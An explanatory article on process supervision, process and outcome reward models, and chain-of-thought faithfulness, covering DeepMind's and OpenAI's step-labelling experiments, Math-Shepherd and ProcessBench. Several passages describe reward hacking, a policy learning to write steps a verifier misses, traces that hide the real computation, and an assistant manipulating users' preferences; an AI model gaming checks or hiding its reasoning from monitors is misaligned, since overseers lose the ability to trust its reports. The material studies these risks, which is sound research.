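# Process supervision, step verification and trace editing: how far they control a model's intermediate reasoning

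## Reasoning traces, steps and the ways to act on them

A language model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. In process supervision, developers reward or penalise individual steps of the trace during training. In step verification, a person, a second model or a program checks the steps for errors. In trace editing, a person or program changes the words of the trace.

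A school arithmetic problem can illustrate all of these methods. Three boxes hold 12 pens each, and someone removes 6 pens. How many remain? The correct working is 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 6 = 30. Suppose a model writes "3 × 12 = 34" on one line and "34 − 4 = 30" on the next. Both lines are wrong, but the product and the amount subtracted are each 2 too low, so the errors cancel and the answer is still right.

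### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. In each cycle it takes in all the text so far, including the question, and computes one more token. The software appends that token and the cycle starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k),$$

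where $S_0$ is the question, $S_k$ is the text after $k$ cycles, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". Nothing else passes from one cycle to the next. (Real systems do keep a cache of intermediate values to save time, but it holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the text.) Levy and colleagues compare this to a person alone with a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can add one word before each reset. Anything the person needs later has to go on the board.

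So when the model starts its second line about the pens, the "34" in its first line is part of its input, and a different number there might lead to a different second line. But the model doesn't have to use the product from its first line. The question is also part of its input, so it could work out 36 from "three boxes" and "12 pens" without writing it down.

Such unwritten work has a limit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, any sufficiently long chain of dependent calculations has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. That length depends on the model, and the newest models can do more without writing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra,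 released in September 2026, can complete a much larger set of tasks with no trace.

Many reasoning models mark where the trace ends and the answer begins. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) uses a training template with instructions to put the reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. Software can then grade the answer and ignore the reasoning.

### What counts as a step

A step is one unit of a trace, but a trace has no natural divisions. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, count each line as a step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, do the same, and first trained their model to write one step per line so that its solutions would be easy to split into steps.

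The long traces of later models are harder to divide into steps. *TRACES* (2026) reports no consensus on what a step is and lists four ways of cutting a trace: by token or sentence, by paragraph, at special markers or points where the model's uncertainty changes, and by asking a model to do it. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most researchers cut at every blank line. Its own rule cuts at a blank line only when a sentence ends just before it, which works better for code and long algebra. It avoids using a large model, which may cut differently each time and may alter the text. *StepWiser* (2025) cuts by purpose. Each chunk should do one thing, such as setting up an equation, and a new chunk begins when the purpose changes, for example from solving to checking.

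How a trace is divided into steps affects which errors a check can catch. With one step per line, the first step of the pens trace is plainly false. If both lines form a single step, that step goes from the question to the correct number, so a checker that looks only at each step's result will pass it. Dividing by token locates the error exactly at "34", which is what an editor needs, but a judge must then also rate a lone "×".

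### Checking the answer and checking the steps

Outcome supervision is training feedback based only on the final result, while process supervision is feedback on each step. Both need a verifier, which is any person, model or program that judges whether a step or solution is correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) divides verifiers into symbolic ones (an answer checker, a compiler, a proof checker), learned ones and hybrids of the two.

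An outcome check passes the pens trace because its final answer, 30, matches the reference answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies right answers of this kind as numerical coincidences. Its example is simplifying 16/64 by striking out the two sixes, an invalid step that gives the correct result, 1/4. Giving the verifier the reference answer does not help here, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes, because the error does not change the final answer.

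A step check flags the first line, but whether it flags the second depends on the standard. "34 − 4 = 30" is a true equation, so a calculator will pass it, but a verifier that also reads the question will reject it because 6 pens left the boxes, not 4. Uesato and colleagues ask at each line whether the steps so far are correct, so every line after the first serious mistake also counts as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues supervise only as far as the first mistake. In longer traces, a model may write a wrong line and correct it three lines later, so the standard must also specify whether that line counts as an error.

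People cannot mark every step of millions of traces, so developers train models to do it. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to score a solution by whether its final answer is right, while a process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. In Uesato and colleagues' version, both models make a prediction after every step, but the ORM predicts whether the final answer will match the reference and the PRM predicts whether the steps so far are correct. The flawed pens trace is therefore labelled correct in an ORM's training data but incorrect from the first line in a PRM's.

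PRMs also differ in how they reach a score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes discriminative PRMs, which turn the question and the text so far directly into a number between 0 and 1, and generative PRMs, which write a critique of the step before scoring it.

The simplest use of either kind of reward model is best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities for its steps, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. Suppose a PRM gives the steps of the flawed pens trace 0.05 and 0.40, and those of a correct trace 0.98 and 0.97. The products are 0.02 and about 0.95, so best-of-N keeps the correct trace. An ORM that had learned its targets perfectly would score the two traces equally. Best-of-N only selects among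 traces the model already produces and does not change the model itself.

### Training on a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning changes the model. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and each complete attempt at a task a rollout. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that has most improved models in mathematics and code. Software compares the answer with a known solution or runs the program against tests, so nobody has to read the rollout. DeepSeek-AI trained its R1-Zero model this way. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model used the tags, and it did not constrain the content of the reasoning.

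The algorithm behind that training is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy attempts the same question several times. The algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the average of the group, then makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. If rollout $i$ earns reward $r_i$, every token in it receives the same advantage,

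$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Two further terms keep each update small and hold the policy near a reference copy of the model.

*DeepSeekMath* also gives a process-supervised version. A PRM scores each step, the algorithm normalises the scores over all steps in the group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. The table applies both versions to four imagined rollouts on the pens problem. It assumes a perfect PRM that gives each step 1 until the first mistake and 0 from then on.

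| Rollout | Outcome version, every token | Process version, line 1 | Process version, line 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 6 = 30 | +1 | +2.58 | +1.29 |
| 3 × 12 = 34; 34 − 4 = 30 | +1 | −1.55 | −0.77 |
| 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 4 = 32 | −1 | +0.52 | −0.77 |
| 3 + 12 = 15; 15 − 6 = 9 | −1 | −1.55 | −0.77 |

Under the outcome version, the flawed trace earns as much as the correct one, and "3 × 12 = 36" in the third rollout is penalized for a later mistake. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem. The process version has the correct sign in every cell, but the correct line in the third rollout still earns much less than the same line in the first because the later mistake counts against it.

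That table makes the PRM look better than it is. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that an outcome reward is sparse but hard to cheat when the verifier is trustworthy, whereas a PRM gives denser feedback but is itself a learned model that can be biased or badly calibrated. A policy trained against a PRM may start reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

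### Changing the text

An edit to a reasoning trace supplies the correct text, whereas a score only marks a line as bad. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which an editor (a script, a language model or a mixture) finds the first point where a trace fails, replaces the shortest span needed to fix it, and lets the model continue from the corrected text. If the continuation also fails, the editor edits again. The paper deals with failures to follow instructions about how to reason, such as a request to reason in Chinese, but the procedure suits arithmetic equally well.

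In the pens example, the editor replaces 34 with 36, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The model may write "36 − 6 = 30", or it may repeat its earlier mistake and write "36 − 4 = 32". In the second case, a correct edit has made a right answer wrong, and the answer stays wrong until a second edit changes the 4 to a 6. Developers can make edits like these while the model works, or collect them as training data.

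### Three questions about control

People who talk about controlling a model's reasoning may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

One question is whether the written steps meet a standard. The standard may be correctness, as in the pens example, or it may concern format, language or good conduct. Some standards are instructions about how to write the trace, and a model's reasoning controllability is the degree to which it follows them. A verifier can check whether the steps meet any of these standards from the question, the instruction and the trace, without knowing what happened inside the model.

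Another question is whether the written steps produce the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer, and the pens trace gives some reason to doubt it because its two errors cancel exactly. That may be luck, or the model may have computed 30 without writing anything down and then filled in steps that end there. The text would be the same in both cases. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, count a step as faithful only if the model's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding helps to cause the output. Since nobody can observe this from the text, researchers often test behaviour instead. They change a step and see whether the answer changes, or, as in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026),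 they check whether the trace can be used to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question.

Even a step that the model uses may be a poor explanation. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program needs the earlier terms to compute 42, but those terms do not show the rule it applied. The program could also add 10 to every number it stores and subtract the 10 before use. Its answers would be just as accurate, but anyone who read the stored numbers as the actual terms would be wrong.

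Monitorability, which is easily confused with faithfulness, is the degree to which a reader of the trace can tell what the model is doing, so it depends on the reader. Li and colleagues define it for a given class of monitors, which must detect some target property better than a baseline on held-out cases. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) assesses whether a person can follow the trace and whether the trace contains all the reasoning that the answer needed. If the model really did use 34 and 4, the trace is faithful, but a monitor that is weak at arithmetic will still miss the error. A competent monitor will correctly report that the written solution contains a false product even if the two lines played no part in producing the answer. Monitorability also depends on which text the monitor receives. Some developers release only a summary of the trace, and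 "the model multiplied, then subtracted" would hide the 34.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how closely faithfulness and monitorability are related. Davies and Bearman treat faithfulness as one of several conditions for monitoring. The others are that the model produces a trace and needs it for hard reasoning, that the trace is readable, that the monitor catches harm, and that reading the trace improves on watching actions alone. Li and colleagues hold that evidence for either property does not establish the other. These positions are more compatible than they sound. A monitor can pass a test on unfaithful traces, but someone who expects it to work on untested cases is probably relying on the trace to reflect what the model does.

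Training may not preserve both the standard and the link to the answer. When the reward depends only on the answer, training puts little pressure on the trace except to help reach that answer, though Korbak and colleagues note that rewards on the visible output can still shape the trace indirectly. Process supervision adds direct pressure on the wording. Korbak and colleagues warn that this may make traces less faithful, but they also allow that it could lead models to reason more safely. A policy trained against a step verifier might learn to write "3 × 12 = 36" every time and to calculate with the 36. It might equally learn to write the line because it scores well and produce the answer some other way, and it would pass the step check in either case.

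## People marking each step: two experiments in school and competition mathematics

In November 2022 DeepMind published a comparison of outcome and process supervision on school word problems, and in May 2023 OpenAI published a larger one on competition problems. Both companies recruited people to mark the steps. In April 2022 the research group Ought had set out the reasons for trying this, which went well beyond mathematics.

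### The argument for supervising process

*Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, Ought, 2022) places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At the outcome end, training adjusts every part of a system to raise one overall score. The essay's example is MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human data. One of MuZero's networks looks like a model of the world, but training tunes all the networks together for reward, so that network need not represent anything a person could interpret. At the process end, people split a task into pieces they understand and judge each piece on its own merits. For example, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they had no record of similar telescopes to go on.

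Ought gives two reasons to prefer supervising the process over supervising outcomes. One is that some tasks have no outcome to learn from, or none that arrives in time. Developers can measure within minutes whether a video keeps people watching, but they must wait thirty years to score a thirty-year forecast. AI trained on outcomes will therefore tend to improve faster at persuasion and entertainment than at policy or long-range planning. If people can break a long task into short steps, they can demonstrate and judge those steps.

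The other reason is that a capable system may game an outcome measure. No such measure fully separates things that seem good from things that are good, and if tampering with a sensor is the easiest way to raise the score, strong enough optimisation will eventually find it. Uesato and colleagues, who ran the DeepMind experiment, explain how process feedback might remove the incentive. In their example, an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction over many conversations can gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later shift in their preferences does not change the reward for the action that caused it, so training gives the assistant no incentive to cause such shifts.

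Ought concedes that developers have a strong incentive to optimise for outcomes. A developer whose system has separate, understandable parts can almost always improve a given metric by training the whole system end to end, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. Ought hoped that advanced process-based systems might reject such changes to themselves. A reader of Ought's post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, doubted that anyone maintaining a system would build in such a rule while under pressure to optimise the outcome. The essay's own account of structured vision and language systems losing to end-to-end ones supports the reader's doubt.

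The idea is older than the essay, and Ought credits it mainly to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Jonathan Uesato. *Thoughts on process based supervision*, a later forum post, notes that the idea is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

The two experiments tested only a small part of this argument. Ought had in mind systems built from components whose jobs a person could check, but the "process" in both experiments is text that a single network writes. The experiments could show how supervising either the reasoning or the answers affects both, but not how process supervision performs when no outcome is available, because they used problems with an answer key.

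### DeepMind's comparison on school word problems

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with written solutions and whole-number answers, and kept 1,319 problems for testing. All their models came from one language model with 70 billion parameters. They gave the *prompted* model five worked examples in its prompt and fine-tuned the *imitation* model on the written solutions. They count imitation as process supervision because the model learns from every line of a solution as well as its answer.

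Some models then went through expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces many solutions, a filter keeps the good ones, and fine-tuning on those produces the next model. The team tried three filters. The first kept solutions with the right final answer. The second kept the solution that an outcome reward model (ORM) scored highest out of 96. The third built each solution line by line, using a process reward model (PRM) to choose the best of 96 candidates for each step.

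At test time every model produced 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, the team took the most common answer and picked a random solution that reached it. With a reward model, they summed the scores of the solutions that reached each answer, took the answer with the largest total and chose its highest-scoring solution.

People supplied the labels for the PRM. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed a test by finding the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. A major mistake was a step that gave incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The labellers could see the reference solution as they worked. The team discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. At first the team had also asked for a corrected version of each bad step, but labellers wrote the result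 of a calculation before the calculation, or changed a valid approach to bring it closer to the reference solution.

The experiment's two main measures were final-answer error, the share of test problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of *correctly answered* problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Trace error covers only correctly answered problems because software can reject wrong answers but would miss these mistakes. For each of ten models, people checked 200 correctly answered problems. The brackets in the table give trace error first when both raters had to find a mistake, then when one was enough.

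| Start | Filter in reinforcement learning | Choice among 96 solutions | Trace error, % | Final-answer error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Right answer | Majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| Imitation | Right answer | Majority vote | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 20.2 |
| Imitation | None | Majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Prompted | Right answer | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Imitation | Right answer | ORM | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
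| Imitation | None | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Imitation | None | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
| Prompted | ORM | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Imitation | ORM | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Imitation | PRM | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

With majority voting, the prompted model trained on right answers and the plain imitation model have similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%, but the prompted model more often reaches a right answer through flawed working. Out of 100 problems, it gets about 61 right with sound working and 15 right with a flaw somewhere, while the imitation model gets about 69 right with sound working and 9 with a flaw. However, the prompted model needed only one to four tokens of supervision per question, while the imitation model needed hundreds.

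The team picked one flawed solution as an especially bad example. In the problem, a man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly calculated that he uses six a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that a day contains two days, multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12. Both multiplications are correct, so checking them with a calculator would not reveal an error. Training on the answer did not reward the model for writing sentences that made sense.

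These trace error figures are noisy. Two raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a solution with a correct answer was sound, but most solutions were sound, so much of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. The team suggests that mistakes are subtler when the answer is right. Still, the prompted model has the higher trace error whether one rater or both must find a mistake for it to count.

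### An answer-trained model that learned to judge steps

The team had not expected the ORM's predictions to agree more often with the human step labels (85%) than with labels based on final answers (77%), since it had learned only from final answers.

The ORM's training labels may partly explain this. If a solution starts well and goes wrong near the end, the labels mark even its good early lines as incorrect. Those lines look just like lines from successful solutions, so the ORM tends to rate them highly, as the people did. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern also held on the last line alone, where the two sets of labels differ only if a right answer follows from bad working. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than checking the final answer by computing it internally.

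Using the ORM to choose among the imitation model's solutions also cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with right answers, so an ORM that tracked only the answer could not have done that. Reinforcement learning against the ORM's score instead of the right answer reduced the prompted model's trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. The team warns that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

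The same finding makes it harder to tell what the human step labels contributed. With the imitation model, trace error was 3.5% when the PRM chose the solutions and 4.4% when the ORM did, a difference of about two solutions in 200. After reinforcement learning the order reversed, with 3.8% for the PRM and 3.4% for the ORM. The PRM was also not fully independent of the ORM, because the team had so few step labels that they started it from the ORM's parameters. The experiment's clearest evidence for process supervision therefore comes from the models that imitated written solutions, and it shows rather little about the effect of marking steps as right or wrong.

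Sounder traces did seem to help in deciding when a model should decline to answer. Uesato and colleagues let the models skip the 30% of problems on which the chosen solution had the lowest reward-model score. Final-answer error on the rest fell fivefold for the imitation model with a PRM, from 14.1% to 2.7%, but only threefold for the prompted model trained on right answers. The team thinks a reward model's confidence estimates may be better when the steps are reliable, but did not establish this.

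### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about eighty times as many step labels. The problems came from MATH, a dataset of high-school competition mathematics. A version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained on human feedback wrote the solutions. Labelling them took more expertise than labelling school arithmetic. In a talk about the project, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) recalled recruiting mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's.

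The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading, which let the team postpone deciding how to treat them. One problem in the dataset is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The first two steps of one solution only outline the plan, and the labeller marked both neutral. The third step wrongly factors 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000. The labeller marked it negative and stopped there, after about four and a half minutes. The solution went on for another thirteen steps and ended with the answer 320,000, but the correct answer is 40,000.

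Stopping at the first mistake kept the comparison with outcome supervision fairly simple. Both methods indicate whether a solution contains a mistake, and process supervision also indicates where the first one is.

To avoid using experts' time on obvious blunders, the team spent most of the project showing labellers "convincing" wrong-answer solutions, which the current PRM scored highly even though their final answers were wrong. The PRM had to have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve it. The team retrained the PRM several times and used each new version to choose the next batch. Selecting the most informative examples to label is called active learning. OpenAI publicly released the training set, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

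Multiplying the PRM's step probabilities to score a whole solution penalizes long solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, while thirty equally good steps give 0.55. The team also tested using the lowest step probability as the solution's score, which avoids the multiplication.

To test the reward models, Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out of training, then had each reward model pick one solution per problem. The PRM's picks had the right answer on 78.2% of problems, against 72.4% for the ORM's picks and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. Lightman gives a plausible reason in a talk. On a problem with a lot of algebra, 99 out of 100 solutions may contain a slip, and a model that checks steps can find the correct one when a majority vote cannot.

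However, the large ORM and PRM were trained on very different data. The ORM learned from 100 ordinary samples per problem, roughly ten times as many solutions as the PRM, whose data consisted largely of hard, wrong solutions. To separate the effects of supervision type and data choice, the team trained much smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. One learned from the large PRM's label for every step, another only from its label for the solution as a whole, and a third only from whether the final answer was right.

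The model trained with step-by-step supervision performed best at every dataset size. The model trained on the large PRM's overall judgement of each solution came second, ahead of the one trained on final answers. So part of the ORM's weakness came from its training labels, which reward bad working that reaches the right answer. Lightman attributes the rest to the extra detail in step labels and says that much more data might close that gap. This comparison is better controlled than the large one, though its step labels came from one model grading another's solutions.

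The team also used the small models to test active learning, which was too expensive to repeat with people marking the steps. Training mostly on convincing wrong answers was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as training on a uniform sample. The team also tried repeatedly retraining the model that chose the examples, as it had in the main project, but this brought no further gain and made the process unstable for reasons the team could not diagnose.

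The last test used American exams released after GPT-4's pretraining data was collected. These were Advanced Placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, and the AMC mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | ORM, % correct | PRM, % correct | Majority vote, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
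| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, including chemistry and physics, for which it had no step labels in training. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP subjects, so it generalized less well. The samples are small, and the PRM beat the ORM in calculus by only eight questions. Even the chemistry and physics questions closely resemble the training problems, with short written solutions and definite answers.

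Lightman and colleagues list three changes that could explain why step labels helped here but made so little difference at DeepMind: a more capable base model, far more human feedback and harder problems. The amount of feedback may matter most, since DeepMind's PRM was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, but no experiment varied the three separately.

### Did process supervision align the reasoning for free?

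In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI argued that process supervision directly rewards a model for following reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision may reward a bad process. It added that process supervision has a *negative alignment tax*. An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up to make a system safer, and a high one discourages them from using the safer method. If the tax is negative, the safer method also performs better. OpenAI qualified the claim with "at least in the math domain" and said that nobody knew how far it would generalise.

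The paper supports the performance half of this claim for choosing among solutions. It offers much less support for the idea that process supervision trained a model to reason well, because only the reward model learned from the step labels. Lightman and colleagues state that they kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and did not apply reinforcement learning to it. In the talk, Lightman called training better solvers an open question and said it was puzzling that GPT-4 could learn to recognise wrong steps yet kept writing them.

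Whether a PRM is used to select solutions or to train the solver matters for safety as well as accuracy. A solver trained against the PRM's scores can learn to produce mistakes that the PRM misses, which is a form of reward hacking. Selecting from a fixed pool limits the undetected mistakes to those already in the pool.

OpenAI's paper also measured success by the final answer. It did not report how often the chosen solutions had sound working, so it cannot show directly that the PRM improved the reasoning. DeepMind's study did measure this, and it also trained solvers on step scores. Its imitation model had a final-answer error of 12.9% and a trace error of 3.8% when trained and reranked with a PRM, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% with an ORM. On these figures, process supervision made little difference to final-answer accuracy, and the ORM produced equally sound traces.

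Neither study tested whether the written steps produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the reasoning may take place inside the network and that the written steps need not represent it, especially where a model might deceive. The "tax" excludes the cost of the labels. Lightman and colleagues report collecting about a million, including those left out of PRM800K, and describe the work as very expensive.

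Developers have since moved towards rewarding checkable answers when they train reasoning models, and OpenAI now has a policy against grading reasoning traces in that training. *DeepSeek-R1* rejects learned outcome and process reward models for reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain them. DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI projects developed, DeepSeek dropped them partly because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Researchers still use OpenAI's data, however. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains on PRM800K, and the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held out are now a standard benchmark, MATH500.

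## Step labels made by machines, and how well they find errors

OpenAI had paid for a million expert judgements, which few other research groups could afford. In December 2023, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) replaced the human labellers with a language model and an answer key. This method became a common way to train PRMs. In later tests, these PRMs were reasonably good at picking out right answers but poor at finding mistakes.

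### Labelling a step by what follows it

The method needs problems with known answers and solutions already split into steps. To label each step, a program deletes everything after it and gives the problem and the remaining text to a language model, the *completer*, which finishes the solution several times. The completer samples its words at random, so the continuations differ. The program then labels the step by how many of the final answers match the known answer. Researchers call these Monte Carlo labels because they are estimates from random samples.

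There are two versions. If $N$ continuations end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the known answer is $a^*$, the soft label is the share of continuations that succeed,

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*],$$

and the hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

In the pens problem, the completer might write eight continuations from the false line "3 × 12 = 34". Five go on to 34 − 6 = 28. Two redo the multiplication and reach the correct answer, 30, and one reaches 30 by subtracting 4 instead of 6. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, but the hard label is 1, so the false line is labelled as a correct step in the training data.

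Wang and colleagues used a completer with 7 billion parameters and eight continuations per step to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, and used it to choose among 256 solutions to each test problem, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step. They tested it on the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had held out. When one 70-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the PRM's choices were right 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. When a stronger model wrote them, the PRM's lead over both shrank to less than two percentage points.

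The PRM was also better at choosing solutions to MATH problems than one trained on OpenAI's human labels. The team attributes this to having four times as much data, and to OpenAI's labellers having marked GPT-4 solutions, which differed from those the open models produced in the test.

The team marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the labels. The hard labels agreed with the human marks 86% of the time with four continuations per step. Agreement fell with more continuations, because more wrong steps had a continuation that reached the correct answer by luck.

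### Why the chance of success differs from correctness

Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which depends on the completer as well as the step. Suppose a completer reaches the right answer from a given step one time in ten. The hard label is "correct" if at least one continuation succeeds. The chance of that is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%, with four continuations and $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%, with eight, so with eight the label will be "correct" more often than not. These figures are the same whether the step is false and the completer occasionally repairs it, or the step is true and the rest of the problem is very hard. For a false step, extra sampling therefore makes a wrong label more likely.

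*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a value model, which predicts future success, from a process reward model (PRM), which should judge whether the current step is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction.

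An example that Wang and colleagues used to showcase their PRM also illustrates the difference. A Hungarian exam question concerns an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution that the PRM picked gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30*d*, where *d* is the common difference, but the correct sum is 108 + 15*d*. The PRM scored this step 0.85, which was reasonable as a forecast, since the solution still reached the right values (*d* = −3 and a thirteenth term of −18), but wrong as a judgement of the algebra.

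The distinction also affects how to combine step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. Monte Carlo scores all estimate the chance of the same event, a right final answer, so multiplying them counts that event once per step. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels chose solutions best when they used only the last step's score, while PRMs trained on human or model judgements did better with the product or minimum of all the step scores. A PRM that uses only its last score works much like an ORM.

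### A test of finding the first mistake

Until late 2024, most researchers judged PRMs by best-of-N selection, which measures final answers. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests error detection directly. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, a verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

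In one case, the problem is to find a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 with cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the sign should change. A verifier gets credit only for identifying the third step as wrong, not for saying generally that the answer looks wrong.

Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the solutions and could see the reference answers. The team kept a solution only if three of up to five annotators agreed, and discarded about 30%. It acknowledges that this may have removed some of the hardest cases.

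The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies,

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

where $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first error and $b$ is the share of sound solutions that it passes. This prevents a verifier from scoring well by approving everything. On Omni-MATH, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data passed 95% of sound solutions but found the error in only 4% of flawed ones. The plain average of the two is about 50, but the F1 score is 7.7.

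The annotations also showed that, among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. DeepMind found that an ORM could learn to recognise sound steps on school problems, where bad working seldom leads to a right answer. On Olympiad problems it often did, at least for these 2024 models. This also makes Monte Carlo labels less reliable, because if a completer often reaches right answers through bad steps, the steps before them will be labelled correct too.

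### Human, model and Monte Carlo labels compared

Zhang and colleagues, also on the Qwen team, trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. The table gives each PRM's average accuracy in choosing among eight solutions on seven mathematics and science benchmarks, and its average F1 on ProcessBench.

| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy, % | ProcessBench F1 |
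|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judgements by a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human judgements, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

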